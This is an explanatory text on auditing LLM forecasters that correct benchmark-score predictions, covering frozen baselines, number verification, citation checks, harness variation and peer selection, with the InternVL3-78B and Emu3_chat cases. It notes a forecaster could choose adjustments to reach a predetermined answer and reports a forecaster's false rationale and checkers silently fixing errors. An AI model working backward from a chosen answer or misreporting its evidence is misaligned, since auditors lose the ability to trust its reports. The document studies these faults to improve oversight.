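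### The Trip.com framework: a baseline that nobody can edit

In AuditForecast, one forecaster writes the base probability and the multipliers in a single report, so it could adjust the base to reach a predetermined answer. In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) prevent this by using a pretrained time-series model, TimesFM, to produce the baseline. The researchers work at the travel company Trip.com, and their framework revises TimesFM's forecasts of daily ticket sales.

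The data table has one row per day and four columns: the date, actual sales, the baseline and the final forecast. The forecaster can change only the last column, which starts as a copy of the baseline. It can multiply, add to or cap the values over a range of dates, replace the values for particular days, or apply a list of such edits. The software rejects edits to past sales, the baseline or dates outside the forecast period, and it can also reject duplicate or conflicting edits. A log records each edit's dates, operation, reason and evidence, along with a confidence between 0 and 1.

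One entry covers 6 April 2026, the last day of the Qingming holiday. The baseline was 1,327.4, close to sales on an ordinary weekday. On the same date in 2025, also a holiday, sales were 849.8, while nearby weekdays averaged 1,307.7. The forecaster multiplied the baseline by the ratio of these two figures, 0.65, and a reader can repeat every step. The entry also gives a confidence of 0.7, but this only labels the edit, and the forecaster applied the multiplier in full. In STAR, the confidence weight changes the size of the correction.

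The main case is the 2026 Spring Festival, when sales on this route fall sharply. The baseline did not predict the fall and forecast 842 to 1,449 a day. The forecaster replaced those values with sales from the corresponding days of 2025, which ranged from 347 to 523. This reduced the mean absolute error over the nine holiday days by 88%, from 857 to 102. Prophet, a forecasting program that takes holidays into account, had an error of 507. Liao and colleagues rescaled the data, so the units are arbitrary and only the proportions matter.

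All of this comes from one domestic air route in China. Liao and colleagues also don't compare the edit with automatically copying last year's holiday sales, which is most of what the forecaster did. In a longer test of 126 days and four holidays, the framework had the lowest error during each holiday, but its error over the whole period was slightly higher than Prophet's (186 against 183).

The edits removed about 90% of the baseline's error at New Year, Spring Festival and Labour Day, but only 48% at Qingming. The log helps to explain the weaker result, because it shows that the forecaster edited only the last of Qingming's three days. The log also has gaps, at least in the condensed form that Liao and colleagues publish. The Spring Festival entry lists eight reference days for a nine-day holiday, so a reader can't tell where the ninth value came from.

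### Proof-Carrying Numbers: matching a figure to its source

Recomputing a correction is of little use if the forecaster copied an input wrongly. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes an automatic check for such errors. Each value from a database comes with an identifier and a description of what it measures, including the place, year and unit. When the language model uses the value, it must tag the number with that identifier. The software that displays the answer then looks up the original value and compares the two.

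A tagged number gets a "verified" mark if it matches and a warning if it doesn't. An untagged number gets no mark. The comparison follows a stated rule, which may require exact equality, allow rounding, or accept a close value if the text uses "about". The display software adds the marks, so the model can't produce one by typing a tick.

In Solatorio's example, the database gives the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 5.69201612823412%. The model wrote 5.69%. The rule required exact equality, so the software attached a warning to a correctly rounded figure. The figure would have passed under a rule that allowed rounding to two decimals.

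The method covers only numbers that the model tags and copies directly. It could verify that a predecessor scored 71, but not that the score is 7 points below the baseline, because Solatorio leaves calculated values to future work. A match with the database also doesn't show that the database is right or that the reasoning is sound.

A number can also match its source and still describe the wrong thing. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents how many shares the investment group Point72 held in the games company Take-Two. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, a figure that does appear in a filing, but as the holding of one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares. Across three agents, errors of this type made up 67.5% to 81.8% of the claims that failed any check. Benchmark scores carry the same risk. STAR's table has four versions of MMBench, a test of general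 image understanding, in two languages and two editions. A score copied correctly from the wrong version would pass a check that only matched the number to the table.

### A template for one corrected score

The template below combines these designs for a single benchmark prediction. The example is invented and continues the case of the chart-reading benchmark.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | Exact model variant; benchmark edition, language and scoring rule |
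| Frozen baseline and uncertainty | 78.0, standard deviation 4.0; method version and a copy of the score table |
| Dates | Baseline sealed 3 March; evidence cut-off 3 March; forecaster run 4 March |
| Forecaster version | Model version, full prompt, settings, search tools, order of calls |
| Selection rule | The direct predecessor, plus the three models closest in average score on other benchmarks and no more than twice or less than half the target model's size |
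| Reference models | Predecessor 71; peers 70, 72 and 74; for each, the source, date and test settings |
| Family adjustment | 71 − 78 = −7; no reported work on images since the predecessor |
| Peer adjustment | Mean of peers 72; 72 − 78 = −6 |
| Confidence weight | 0.8, under a rule of 0.8 if both adjustments have the same sign and 0.4 otherwise |
| Arithmetic | Mean adjustment −6.5; −6.5 × 0.8 = −5.2; 78.0 − 5.2 = 72.8, rounded to 73 |
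| Evidence considered but not used | A model that scored 81, outside the size limit; a review that praises chart reading but gives no scores |

The baseline must be fixed before the forecaster sees any evidence. One way to prove this is to publish a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) documents hashes of its study plan and results, with time stamps from an outside service. Readers can verify these without the researchers' help.

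Each adjustment also needs the justification that AuditForecast's scope check requires, which is harder to give for benchmark scores than for news. The predecessor's and peers' scores are normally already in the table the statistical method used to calculate its estimate of 78. Citing them again adds no information unless the forecaster can explain why the method gave them too little weight. For example, the target model may have had only one known score, so the method pulled its estimate towards the average.

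The search software should produce the list of unused evidence, and the forecaster should add only its reasons for rejecting each item. A forecaster that writes its own list can leave out evidence that weakens its case. In the example, the model that scored 81 is the strongest evidence against the correction, and an auditor would want to know whether the size limit was set before anyone saw that score.

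A complete record doesn't guarantee a good correction. The cited scores may be wrong, and the rule for the confidence weight may be arbitrary. With a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.8, the same evidence gives 75.4, and the arithmetic is just as easy to check. Another run may also produce a different record. When Cao and colleagues ran AuditForecast five times on each of 50 questions, the final probability varied with a standard deviation of about 0.04.

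The template can't establish faithfulness either, because a forecaster could settle on 73 first and then choose adjustments that lead there. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) presents a related design, in which a language model gives each argument a numerical strength, a fixed rule combines the strengths, and users can contest them. It describes the resulting explanation as inherently faithful, which is true of the step from the strengths to the decision but not of the model's choice of strengths. To find out whether the predecessor's 71 influenced the 73, an auditor needs an intervention test that changes or removes the 71 and runs the forecaster again.

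## Checking the cited evidence

The template's estimate of 73 is based on four cited scores: the predecessor's 71 and the peers' 70, 72 and 74. An auditor can run six checks on each score. The easiest checks come first, so a citation that fails early needs no further work.

| Check | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the source exist? | An invented report |
| 2. Does it contain the figure? | A misremembered or miscopied score |
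| 3. Does the figure mean what the rationale claims? | A score for another model variant, benchmark version, split or metric |
| 4. Did the testers use comparable conditions? | A difference between tests that looks like a difference between models |
| 5. Was the figure public on the forecast date? | Leakage |
| 6. Is it independent of the other citations? | One measurement counted twice |

### Finding the source and the figure

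Invented references appear even in peer-reviewed work. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Software can catch most invented references by looking up their titles in a database.

A cited source may exist but lack the figure attributed to it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos write that repeated runs can change a benchmark score by 1 to 3 points, and different test software by more than 5. They cite *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) for both figures, but its main text gives neither. It does report differences of more than 20 points between two common ways of writing the prompt, so the claim is sound in substance. An auditor should mark such a figure "not found" rather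 than "false", then check the appendices and earlier versions.

### What the figure measures

A benchmark's name is rarely enough to identify a score. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) replace the name with a path of five levels: family, composite (a collection such as a leaderboard), benchmark, split and metric. Their example is a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH. The full path shows that the figure is accuracy on the advanced-mathematics split of MATH-500, as reported by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A score on the whole of MATH would have a different path, so the auditor would see that the two don't match.

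The model's name needs the same care. In STAR's correction for InternVL3-78B, the forecaster cited a score of 88.4 for InternVL2.5-78B-MPO on the English edition of MMBench. The developers' technical report, *InternVL3* (2025), lists 88.3 for InternVL2.5-78B, a different variant. Confusing the two would have done no harm here, but only because their scores happen to be nearly equal. The benchmark's edition matters more, because the developers report 89.0 for InternVL3-78B itself on the original English edition and 87.7 on the revised one.

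STAR's estimate for InternVL3-78B was 88.65, and Wang and colleagues report an error of 0.15, so the true score in their table must be 88.5 or 88.8. The developers report 89.0, which differs from either score by more than STAR's reported error.

### Same number, wrong cell

Automatic number matching, as in Proof-Carrying Numbers, can settle the second check but not the third. In *Same-Number Citation Swaps*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this gap on company reports, where the same value often appears in several table cells. Their verifier was Jev, a model that answers a yes-or-no question with a probability. They asked it whether the cited evidence supported a calculation, and counted a probability of 0.8 or more as acceptance.

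The first test covered ordinary errors. GPT-4.1-mini answered each of 96 questions twice and cited a location for every number it used. In 27 of the 192 answers, the result was right but the citations didn't support it. The verifier, Jev, rejected all 27, as did a simple rule that checked only whether each number, with its sign, appeared at the cited location. Jev accepted 142 answers that were both correct and properly cited, and the rule accepted 141, so Jev added almost nothing to number matching on these errors.

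Xu and colleagues kept the question, the numbers and the arithmetic fixed and moved one citation to another cell with the same value, so checking the number alone could not reveal the change. One question asked for Intel's cumulative return relative to a technology index in 2010, which is 157 divided by 191. The index also stood at 191 in 2011, so the swapped citation pointed to the right number in the wrong year. Other swaps were harmless because both cells recorded the same fact. For example, a closing balance can be the same fact as the next period's opening balance.

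Jev accepted four of the six citations that were now wrong and rejected two of the six that were still valid. Xu and colleagues then repeated the column heading next to each citation, although it was already in the table Jev was given. They retested the four wrong citations that differed from the original only by column, and Jev now rejected all four. But the scores for the two valid swaps in this test also fell to 0.785, just below the threshold.

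A larger follow-up used 36 new pages and a reviewer from outside the team. By the reviewer's labels, 15 of the swaps turned a valid citation into a wrong one. Without the added headings, Jev accepted two of the 15 wrong citations and rejected five of the valid originals. It judged both the original and the swapped citation correctly in the other eight cases. Over the whole follow-up, it rejected 25 of 53 valid citations. These results show that a rejection is weak evidence of a bad citation, but the samples are small and constructed and use one verifier, so they can't be used to estimate how often such errors occur in practice.

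When the model cites a benchmark score, the verifier should receive the row and column headings with the figure. A person should review the verifier's rejections of these scores so that evidence isn't deleted automatically.

### How much test conditions change a score

The predecessor's score of 71 is evidence about the target model only if both models take much the same test. Researchers run benchmarks with software called a harness, which writes the prompts, limits the length of the answers and grades them. Its settings can change the score considerably.

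Scores vary even when the same configuration is run again. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes 23 runs of one configuration of LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks for agents that use tools. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. This is probably near the worst case, because the agent's behaviour varies and the language model that marks it also writes new criteria for each run. On most benchmarks, it is more reasonable to expect the 1 to 3 points that Zeng and Papailiopoulos mention.

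Changing the harness or the prompt often has a larger effect. *Rollout Cards* (2026) documents a 14.9-point gap between two published scores for LLaMA-65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with identical model weights. Biderman and colleagues tested two prompt styles on a set of science questions. Mistral-7B's score rose from 50.1% to 72.4% with the second style, while GPT-NeoX-20B's fell from 38.0% to 26.6%. An auditor therefore can't correct for such differences by adding a constant to every score from one harness.

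Published scores for newer models also disagree. *Rufus-Air* (2026) lists three for Qwen3.5-122B on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition: 92.92, 90.36 and 89.48. The competition has only 30 problems, so the highest and lowest scores differ by about one problem. For GPT-OSS-120B on Multi-challenge, NVIDIA published 58.29, while the benchmark owner's leaderboard lists 45.34.

These differences are as large as many corrections. In the template, the predecessor's 71 is 7 points below the baseline of 78. If the developer's harness gives scores 5 points lower than the harness used for the baseline, only 2 of those 7 points come from a difference between the models.

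A cited score can have more unusual faults than a different prompt. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) compares official results from HELM, a public evaluation project, with local reruns. On one benchmark, the official runs and the reruns used different test examples drawn from the same recipe. On another, the Pythia models' official outputs were empty and scored zero, while the reruns produced real answers with low scores. If a peer model's score were zero because its outputs were empty, it would wrongly lower an estimate.

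The information needed to spot these problems is usually missing. Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 published results, and 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. The settings most often missing were the limit on answer length and the temperature, which controls how random the output is. When several organizations reported the same metric, 94 of 181 groups of scores differed by more than 5%. Among all model and benchmark pairs with more than one reporter, only 7.2% differed by that much.

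For most citations, the result of the fourth check is therefore "unknown". The best remedy is a source that ran all the reference models on one harness. If there isn't one, the forecaster needs a fixed rule for choosing between conflicting scores. *Rufus-Air* ranks the benchmark owner's leaderboard above other sources. Zeng and Papailiopoulos put leaderboards last, after the developers' own publications. The two rules could produce estimates of GPT-OSS-120B's ability 13 points apart. Either rule is defensible if the forecaster adopted it before seeing the scores, but switching between them lets the forecaster pick the figure that suits the correction.

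### Dates and copied scores

A date check must cover the score as well as the document. STAR's date limit applies to the text it retrieves, but the family and peer scores come from its table. Leaderboard maintainers can test an old model at any time, so a predecessor's score may be newer than the forecast it supports. The auditor also needs a dated copy of each cited web page, because pages change and a live link shows only the current version.

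Sources that appear independent may have copied the same score, which is hard to notice. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on open-weight language models, whose trained weights anyone can download. In 22 of them, the developers had taken some or all of the comparison scores from other reports. They had rerun the other models on a single set-up in only eight. Three reports that all give a predecessor model a score of 71 may therefore rest on one measurement. InternVL3's developers took some of their results from benchmark papers and from the OpenCompass leaderboard, which also supplied STAR's table. A forecaster that cited both InternVL3's results and STAR's table could be citing the same test twice.

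STAR's forecaster is meant to assign a higher confidence weight when several sources agree, so a copied score could enlarge the correction even though nobody has tested anything new. Scores that match to the last decimal may be copies, and footnotes often name the original source. The auditor should count agreement only after tracing each score to a separate run.

### Impossible statistics

A forecaster told to weigh sources by credibility may respond to the wrong signs of it. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six language models a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source's estimate was far from the others. The researchers varied how that source backed up its claim, and measured its pull on the model's answer:

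$$\text{pull} = \frac{\text{model's estimate} - \text{mean of the other sources}}{\text{source's estimate} - \text{mean of the other sources}}$$

A pull of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and 1 means it adopted the outlier's figure. If the others average 82% and the outlier gives 49%, an answer of 65.5% has a pull of 0.5.

In one version, the outlier described a sensible method and added statistics that its method could not have produced. It surveyed 2,400 customers, found that 75% stayed, and gave a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. The usual margin of error for a proportion $p$ among $n$ cases is

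$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which here is about 1.7 percentage points on either side. The stated interval is nearly sixty times too narrow.

Impossible statistics had almost as much pull as valid ones. With Claude Opus 4.5, the pull was 0.67 for impossible statistics and 0.68 for valid ones. With GPT-5.4, it was 0.48 and 0.58. Across all six models, adding impossible statistics to the description of the method produced about 74% of the extra pull that valid statistics did. Simple ignorance doesn't explain this, because each model identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time when shown the claim by itself and asked for a statistical review. But no model caught a subtler flaw in a marketing example more than 23% of the time.

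Instructions to check the statistics helped only partly. Pradhan and Goley conclude that even a checklist naming the exact tests made the models discount statistics indiscriminately. That conclusion is slightly too strong for two of the models. The checklist reduced the influence of impossible statistics on GPT-5.4 by 0.22 and that of valid ones by only 0.04. For Opus 4.5, the reductions were 0.39 and 0.18. But the checklist increased the influence of both kinds on Qwen 32B.

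The experiment didn't involve benchmark prediction, and nobody has measured the effect in STAR. But STAR's forecaster sets its own confidence weight, and the stated grounds for a high weight are agreement between sources, a direct family reference and an uncertain baseline. None of these would expose an impossible figure. It would be safer to test the arithmetic in code before the forecaster sees the source, and to use the result to limit the weight. For a score of 71% on 500 questions, the margin of error is about 4 points. A source that claims 71.0 ± 0.1 therefore needs an explanation, though there may be a legitimate one. For example, the interval may describe the average of many reruns.

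### Language models as citation checkers

Language models are good at judging a single claim against a single passage. Liu and colleagues built a set of 1,453 citations, each paired with the passage it relied on. About a third were correct, and the rest were wrong in one of nine ways. The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and scored them with F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. Every model scored above 89 at separating correct from incorrect citations, but the best score fell to about 60 when the models also had to name the type of error.

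With reasoning switched on, the models scored 73 to 87 at identifying altered numbers. They scored 28 to 53 on over-generalization, where a citation stretches a specific finding into a broad one, and 19 to 43 on partial evidence, where the source supports only part of the claim. These low scores mostly measure whether a model can name the error, since a model that picks the wrong label may still have noticed that something is wrong. On altered names and other specific details, the models scored only 39 to 55, and their reasoning showed that they tended to correct such errors silently before judging the citation. When checking benchmark scores, a model that does this could read "InternVL2.5-78B" as the variant the forecaster should have cited.

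The task was also easier than a real audit, because the models received the right passage and annotators had created most of the errors on purpose. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as judges of whole research reports and of the steps that led to them. The researchers inserted one error into a copy of each item, and a judge succeeded if it scored the original higher. The best judges succeeded in 45.7% of cases for reasoning errors, 54.5% for tool-use errors and 47.5% for errors in the final report. Ties counted as failures, so 50% isn't the chance level, but the judges still missed many errors.

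The judges did better when they saw only the relevant part of a report. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 38.0% to 55.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 32.5% to 56.9%. An audit should therefore give the checker one claim at a time, with the cited passage and its headings, and never ask whether the whole rationale is well supported.

A person should open the source when much of the correction depends on the citation, for instance if removing it would move the final estimate by more than a point. They should also open it when the checker rejects the citation, since many rejected citations will be valid, and when the citation supports a score for a model or benchmark whose name resembles another's. A person also needs to check claims of absence, such as "No reported work on images since the predecessor", because confirming them requires searching everything the developer published.

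### One citation through all six checks

Suppose the forecaster in the chart-reading example writes, "The predecessor scored 71, according to its technical report, and a competitor's report confirms this." The evidence cut-off is 3 March.

A search finds the technical report, and software finds 71.0 in its main table, so the citation passes the first two checks. The language-model checker then gives a support probability of 0.6, and a person opens the table. The 71.0 is in the correct row but in the column for the validation questions, and the forecast is about the test questions. The predecessor's test score, two columns to the right, is 74.0.

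The developer used its own harness for that score, while the baseline comes from leaderboard results. The leaderboard now lists the predecessor at 73, which would be a better comparison, but the forecaster could not have used that entry because it dates from 10 March. The auditor keeps 74.0 and notes that the conditions differ. A footnote in the competitor's report gives the developer's table as the source of its 71, so the report repeats the score from the wrong column and does not confirm it.

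Replacing 71 with 74 shrinks the family adjustment from −7 to −4. The peer adjustment is still −6, so the mean adjustment is −5. Both adjustments are still negative, so the confidence weight stays at 0.8. The correction becomes −4.0 instead of −5.2, and the supported estimate is 74.0 instead of 72.8, whether or not the forecaster would have changed its own answer.

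## Using reference models to find an overestimate

The chart-reading example has four checked references: the predecessor, with a corrected score of 74, and three peers at 70, 72 and 74. The baseline estimate of 78 is higher than all of them, which suggests an overestimate. A different choice of models might have suggested the opposite, so the auditor needs a procedure that stops anyone from picking the models to suit the answer.

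### The comparison step by step

1. Fix the selection rule before looking at any scores on the target benchmark.
2. List every model that satisfies the rule, including those that count against the correction.
3. Find the range of their scores and the median.
4. Measure how far the baseline estimate lies from the median and from the nearest end of the range.
5. Leave out each reference in turn and repeat steps 3 and 4.

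In the example, the references range from 70 to 74, with a median of 73. The baseline is 4 points above the highest reference and 5 above the median. This result does not depend on any single citation. If any one model is left out, the median stays between 72 and 74, so the baseline is still 4 to 6 points above it. The baseline also stays 4 points above the highest reference, because two models scored 74.

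The selection rule matters more. The template's size limit excluded a model that scored 81. Including it would put the baseline of 78 inside the range of reference scores, but would raise the median only from 73 to 74. So the size limit affects whether 78 is above every comparable model's score, but not whether it is above the typical score. By choosing which three of the five models to include, someone could report an average as low as 72 or as high as 76.3.

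Being above every reference is also weak evidence by itself. If the target model were just another member of the group, it would have a one in five chance of being above the other four. The size of the gap relative to the spread among the references matters more.

A good rule for choosing reference models leaves nothing to judgement. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used a program to choose five similar models to show GPT-5.5. It considered only models with a known score on the benchmark and on at least five others where the target model's score was also known, then took the five whose scores correlated best with the target's. This works for a predictor that is given all the shared scores, but it is risky for a simple comparison of ranges. Correlation measures whether two models do well and badly on the same benchmarks, not how high their scores are, so a model that scores exactly 20 points below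 the target on every benchmark correlates with it perfectly.

Choosing peers by distance is safer, where distance is the typical gap between two models' scores on the benchmarks they share. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested several such methods on hidden scores. Averaging all models' scores on the benchmark gave a median error of 15.6% of the true score. Averaging only the models nearest to the target reduced this to 9.4%, compared with 7.8% for BenchPress. A regression first fitted to how the target's scores relate to each correlated model's scores matched BenchPress, but could make predictions for only 72% of the hidden scores.

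### What predecessors and peers contribute

A family reference shows what the same developer achieved before, often with much of the same training data and test software. Several generations also show how much a new version usually gains. *InternVL3* gives the scores of three generations on the original English edition of MMBench, the test of general image understanding:

| Size (billions of parameters) | InternVL2 | InternVL2.5 | InternVL3 |
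|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.4 | 70.7 | 72.6 |
| 2 | 73.2 | 74.7 | 81.1 |
| 8 | 81.7 | 84.6 | 83.4 |
| 26 | 83.4 | 85.4 | – |
| 38–40 | 86.8 | 86.5 | 87.6 |
| 76–78 | 86.5 | 88.3 | 89.0 |

Small models sometimes gained 5 or 6 points in one generation. Models with 26 billion parameters or more never gained more than 2, so a baseline that implies a large gain for a large model needs an explanation. A forecaster that assumes every new version improves will also sometimes be wrong, because two of the eleven changes were slight declines.

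A developer's first model has no predecessor, so peer models are its only references. Peers can also show that a whole model family is unusually strong or weak on a benchmark, which a predecessor can't show.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that BenchPress's predictions got worse when they removed the models most similar to the target. When they instead removed all the models from the target's own developer, the effect did not meet their standard of significance. They conclude that BenchPress relies on models with similar score profiles, regardless of who built them.

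Predecessors may still be useful. One of the two tests had a p-value of 0.011, just above the 0.01 threshold. The experiment also removed all of the developer's models, old and new, so it didn't isolate the effect of the direct predecessor. In STAR's ablation, family evidence and peers each lowered the error by about the same amount.

Recent models make better references than old ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos sorted their models by release date and predicted the newest third from either the oldest third or the middle third. The middle third gave lower errors, so a selection rule should limit how old a reference model can be.

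### The InternVL3-78B case

STAR's best example of a detected overestimate is the baseline estimate of 95.65 for InternVL3-78B on the English edition of MMBench. The forecaster cited the model's predecessor, InternVL2.5-78B-MPO, which scored 88.4, and peers of similar size, which scored between 86.8 and 88.2. It concluded that the baseline was 7 points too high and answered 88.65. Wang and colleagues report that this was 0.15 points from the true score.

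The evidence for an overestimate is strong. The baseline is 7.25 points above the predecessor's score and 7.45 to 8.85 points above the peers' scores. For the baseline to be correct, the model would also need a larger gain than any large InternVL model had made on this benchmark.

The last step of the procedure needs individual scores, which *InternVL3* supplies for five open models of 72 to 78 billion parameters. Here is the comparison with each one left out:

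| Reference left out | Range of the others | Median | Baseline above highest | Baseline above median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8–88.6 | 86.5 | 7.05 | 9.15 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B (85.8) | 86.5–88.6 | 87.4 | 7.05 | 8.25 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B (86.5) | 85.8–88.6 | 87.4 | 7.05 | 8.25 |
| InternVL2-Llama3-76B (86.5) | 85.8–88.6 | 87.4 | 7.05 | 8.25 |
| InternVL2.5-78B (88.3) | 85.8–88.6 | 86.5 | 7.05 | 9.15 |
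| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (88.6) | 85.8–88.3 | 86.5 | 7.35 | 9.15 |

The baseline is at least 7 points above the highest reference in every row. The size limit doesn't affect this finding, although choosing it after the scores were public would normally be a problem. No other model in the developers' table, large or small, scored above 88.6, so the overestimate would have shown up under any rule for choosing references from that table.

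The references don't determine the right answer, though. A forecaster could defend the median of the five (86.5), the middle of STAR's peer range (87.5), or the predecessor's score (88.4). With a true score of 88.5 or 88.8, copying the predecessor's score would have given an error of 0.1 or 0.4, which is about as good as STAR's 0.15 and requires no comparison with peers.

STAR's answer is also higher than every reference the forecaster cited. Subtracting 7 points from the baseline gives 88.65, and it would have taken a correction of 7.25 to reach even the predecessor's 88.4. According to the rationale, InternVL3-78B lacks the MPO optimization that its predecessor had, which is a reason to expect a score below 88.4, although a new generation could reasonably score above all the references.

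MPO stands for mixed preference optimization, a late stage of training in which the model learns from both good and bad answers. The claim that InternVL3-78B was trained without it is false. According to *InternVL3*, the developers applied MPO to all the models in the series. The forecaster may have inferred this from the names, since the predecessor has "MPO" in its name and the new model doesn't.

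The rationale contains a false statement that should have lowered the estimate, yet the estimate was still slightly above the references. Without that statement, 88.65 is easier to defend. An auditor should accept the finding that 95.65 was too high, but should not treat the 0.15-point error as evidence that the forecaster's reasoning was precise.

### When the peers are wrong

The same kind of comparison failed for Emu3_chat, an 8-billion-parameter model, on the same benchmark. STAR compared it with other models of that size that had scored 72 to 73. The true score was 63.8, and STAR missed it by 9.87 points, so its estimate was about 73.7, again slightly above those models' scores.

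Size was a poor basis for choosing the peer group. *InternVL3* lists five models labelled 7B or 8B on this benchmark, with scores between 81.7 and 84.6. When STAR's peers and Emu3_chat are included, the scores of models of roughly this size span more than 20 points. The peer group's scores run only from 72 to 73, a narrow part of that range, so their consistency offers little reassurance.

Wang and colleagues point out that an earlier model in the series, Emu2_chat (37 billion parameters), had scored 63.6. They suggest it would have been a better reference despite the difference in size. That is easy to say once the answer is known, but a forecaster free to choose between 63.6 and 73 would have needed a reason to prefer 63.6, and it might choose badly the next time.

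A fixed rule that always includes the predecessor, Emu2_chat, would have avoided the choice. The references would then be 63.6, 72 and 73. Their median is still 72, so following it would have produced nearly the same error, but the range would have widened from 1 point to 9.4. The range depends this much on one model because the family and peer scores differ, so the estimate deserves little confidence.

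A peer can also suit one benchmark and not another. MiniCPM-V-2 worked well as a reference for AKI-4B on English image understanding. STAR also used it, with GLM-4v-9B, for CCBench, the Chinese culture test. Both peers had training aimed at Chinese, which AKI-4B lacked. STAR predicted that AKI-4B would score 41.28, but its true score was 25.7. The auditor should check whether each peer resembles the target model in the skill that the benchmark tests.

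### When the baseline chooses its own peers

Peer models can check the baseline only if they were chosen independently of it. When Wang and colleagues explain STAR's method, they say it identifies peers by similar performance on shared benchmarks. But in the appendix on running costs, they call them "CPMF-predicted peer models", and CPMF is the statistical method that produces the baseline.

If the appendix is right, a comparison with reference models can miss an inflated baseline, because the same error can affect which models are chosen. Suppose the target model in the chart-reading example belongs with models that score 70 to 74, but the statistical method overrates it and ranks it among models that scored 77, 78 and 80. The median of those three scores is 78, the same as the baseline estimate, so the forecaster would report that the comparison confirms the baseline.

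This could happen even under the description in the main text, because the newer models in STAR's hardest test have only 1.4 known scores on average, and almost any model looks similar on one benchmark. Correlation doesn't help with so few scores. Two points always lie on a straight line, so two models with two benchmarks in common have a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, unless one of them has the same score on both.

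Even five shared results can give a misleading correlation. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a correlation of 0.99 between a benchmark of professional work and a benchmark of web search, based on the five models with scores on both. They attribute it to the sample, since all five were leading models and the strongest tended to do best on everything. Their rule for choosing peers requires five shared benchmarks, so a typical target in STAR's hardest test would have no eligible peers.

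InternVL3-78B was an easy case because its baseline was higher than any real model's score. Even a circular search could find only peers that were weaker than the baseline implied. For a target in the middle of the table, a circular search can always find models whose scores match an inflated estimate. Emu3_chat fits this pattern, with a true score of 63.8 and peers at 72 to 73. A baseline estimate in the seventies for Emu3_chat would be consistent with circular selection, while one near 64 would point to some other cause.

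An auditor can test for circularity by lowering all of the target model's predicted scores by, say, 8 points and rerunning the peer selection. If the list changes, the baseline is affecting which peers are used to check it. Selecting peers using only measured scores on other benchmarks fixes this. When there are too few of those scores, the auditor can use facts such as release date, image encoder and training method, but should then treat the peers as weak evidence.

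### When the target model really is better

A baseline above every reference can be correct, because a new model is sometimes better than all its references. InternVL3-78B beat the five large models in the developers' table by 0.4 to 3.2 points. Moving its estimate to their median would have made it too low.

To tell a real advantage from an inflated baseline, the auditor can compare the target with the same references on other benchmarks. If the target beats them by 7 points elsewhere, a 7-point lead here is plausible. *InternVL3* gives scores for both InternVL3-78B and InternVL2.5-78B on fifteen other benchmarks from STAR's table. The change from the older model to the newer one ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 9.0, with a median gain of 1.4. Adding 1.4 to the older model's 88.3 gives 89.7, close to the 89.0 that the developers report for the newer model. The baseline implied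 a gain of more than 7 points, which occurred on only one of the fifteen benchmarks.

That benchmark was MMVet, which combines several visual skills, and the older model had scored 72.3 on it. The 9-point gain recovered about a third of the points the older model had missed. On MMBench, moving from 88.4 to 95.65 would have eliminated more than 60% of the older model's errors. Points are harder to gain near the top of the scale, so comparing the share of errors removed is fairer than comparing points.

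This check needs a reasonable number of known scores, because a forecaster with only one or two can't reliably distinguish a model that is better overall from one that happens to be better at one thing. InternVL3-78B scored 9 points higher than its predecessor on MMVet but slightly lower on RealWorldQA, a test of spatial reasoning, so a forecaster who had only one of these scores would have reached a different conclusion depending on which one it was.

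Training documentation can help explain where a model should improve. InternVL3's developers increased their fine-tuning data from 16.3 million to 21.7 million examples, adding material such as scientific diagrams and video. They added no data for visual grounding (locating the object that a phrase describes), and they suspect this is why the largest model's average on grounding tests fell from 92.3 to 91.4. Such evidence suggests whether a score will rise or fall, but rarely by how many points.

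If the target is stronger than every model in the table, observational scaling laws may be more suitable. This method estimates how a benchmark score rises with general capability and extends the trend to stronger models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos consider it the better match when the target has no comparably strong peer. On their own table, it was less accurate than BenchPress, with a median error of 5.9 points against 4.6, because it needs a set of benchmarks with scores for nearly all the models.

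### BenchPress as a second estimate

The auditor can compare both the baseline and the references with a second statistical estimate. BenchPress is a good candidate because it works differently from STAR's baseline. It uses no text about the models, and it converts scores to a scale without a ceiling, which makes it less likely to produce impossible or extreme scores near 100.

BenchPress is a rank-2 predictor because it uses two values for each model and two for each benchmark. To check whether two were enough, Zeng and Papailiopoulos examined small blocks of the table with no missing scores. In every block, two underlying factors accounted for more than 90% of the variation among models. Two values also remained the best choice on the converted scale when the researchers removed the newest 17 models and predicted each one's remaining scores from older models and some of its own scores.

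The published BenchPress table does not include InternVL3-78B or MMBench, so the auditor would have to run the method on STAR's table. The software accepts other tables. Its median error was 2.9 points on both HELM, the public evaluation project, and the much larger Every Eval Ever collection, compared with 4.1 and 7.0 points, respectively, from predicting the median score on each benchmark.

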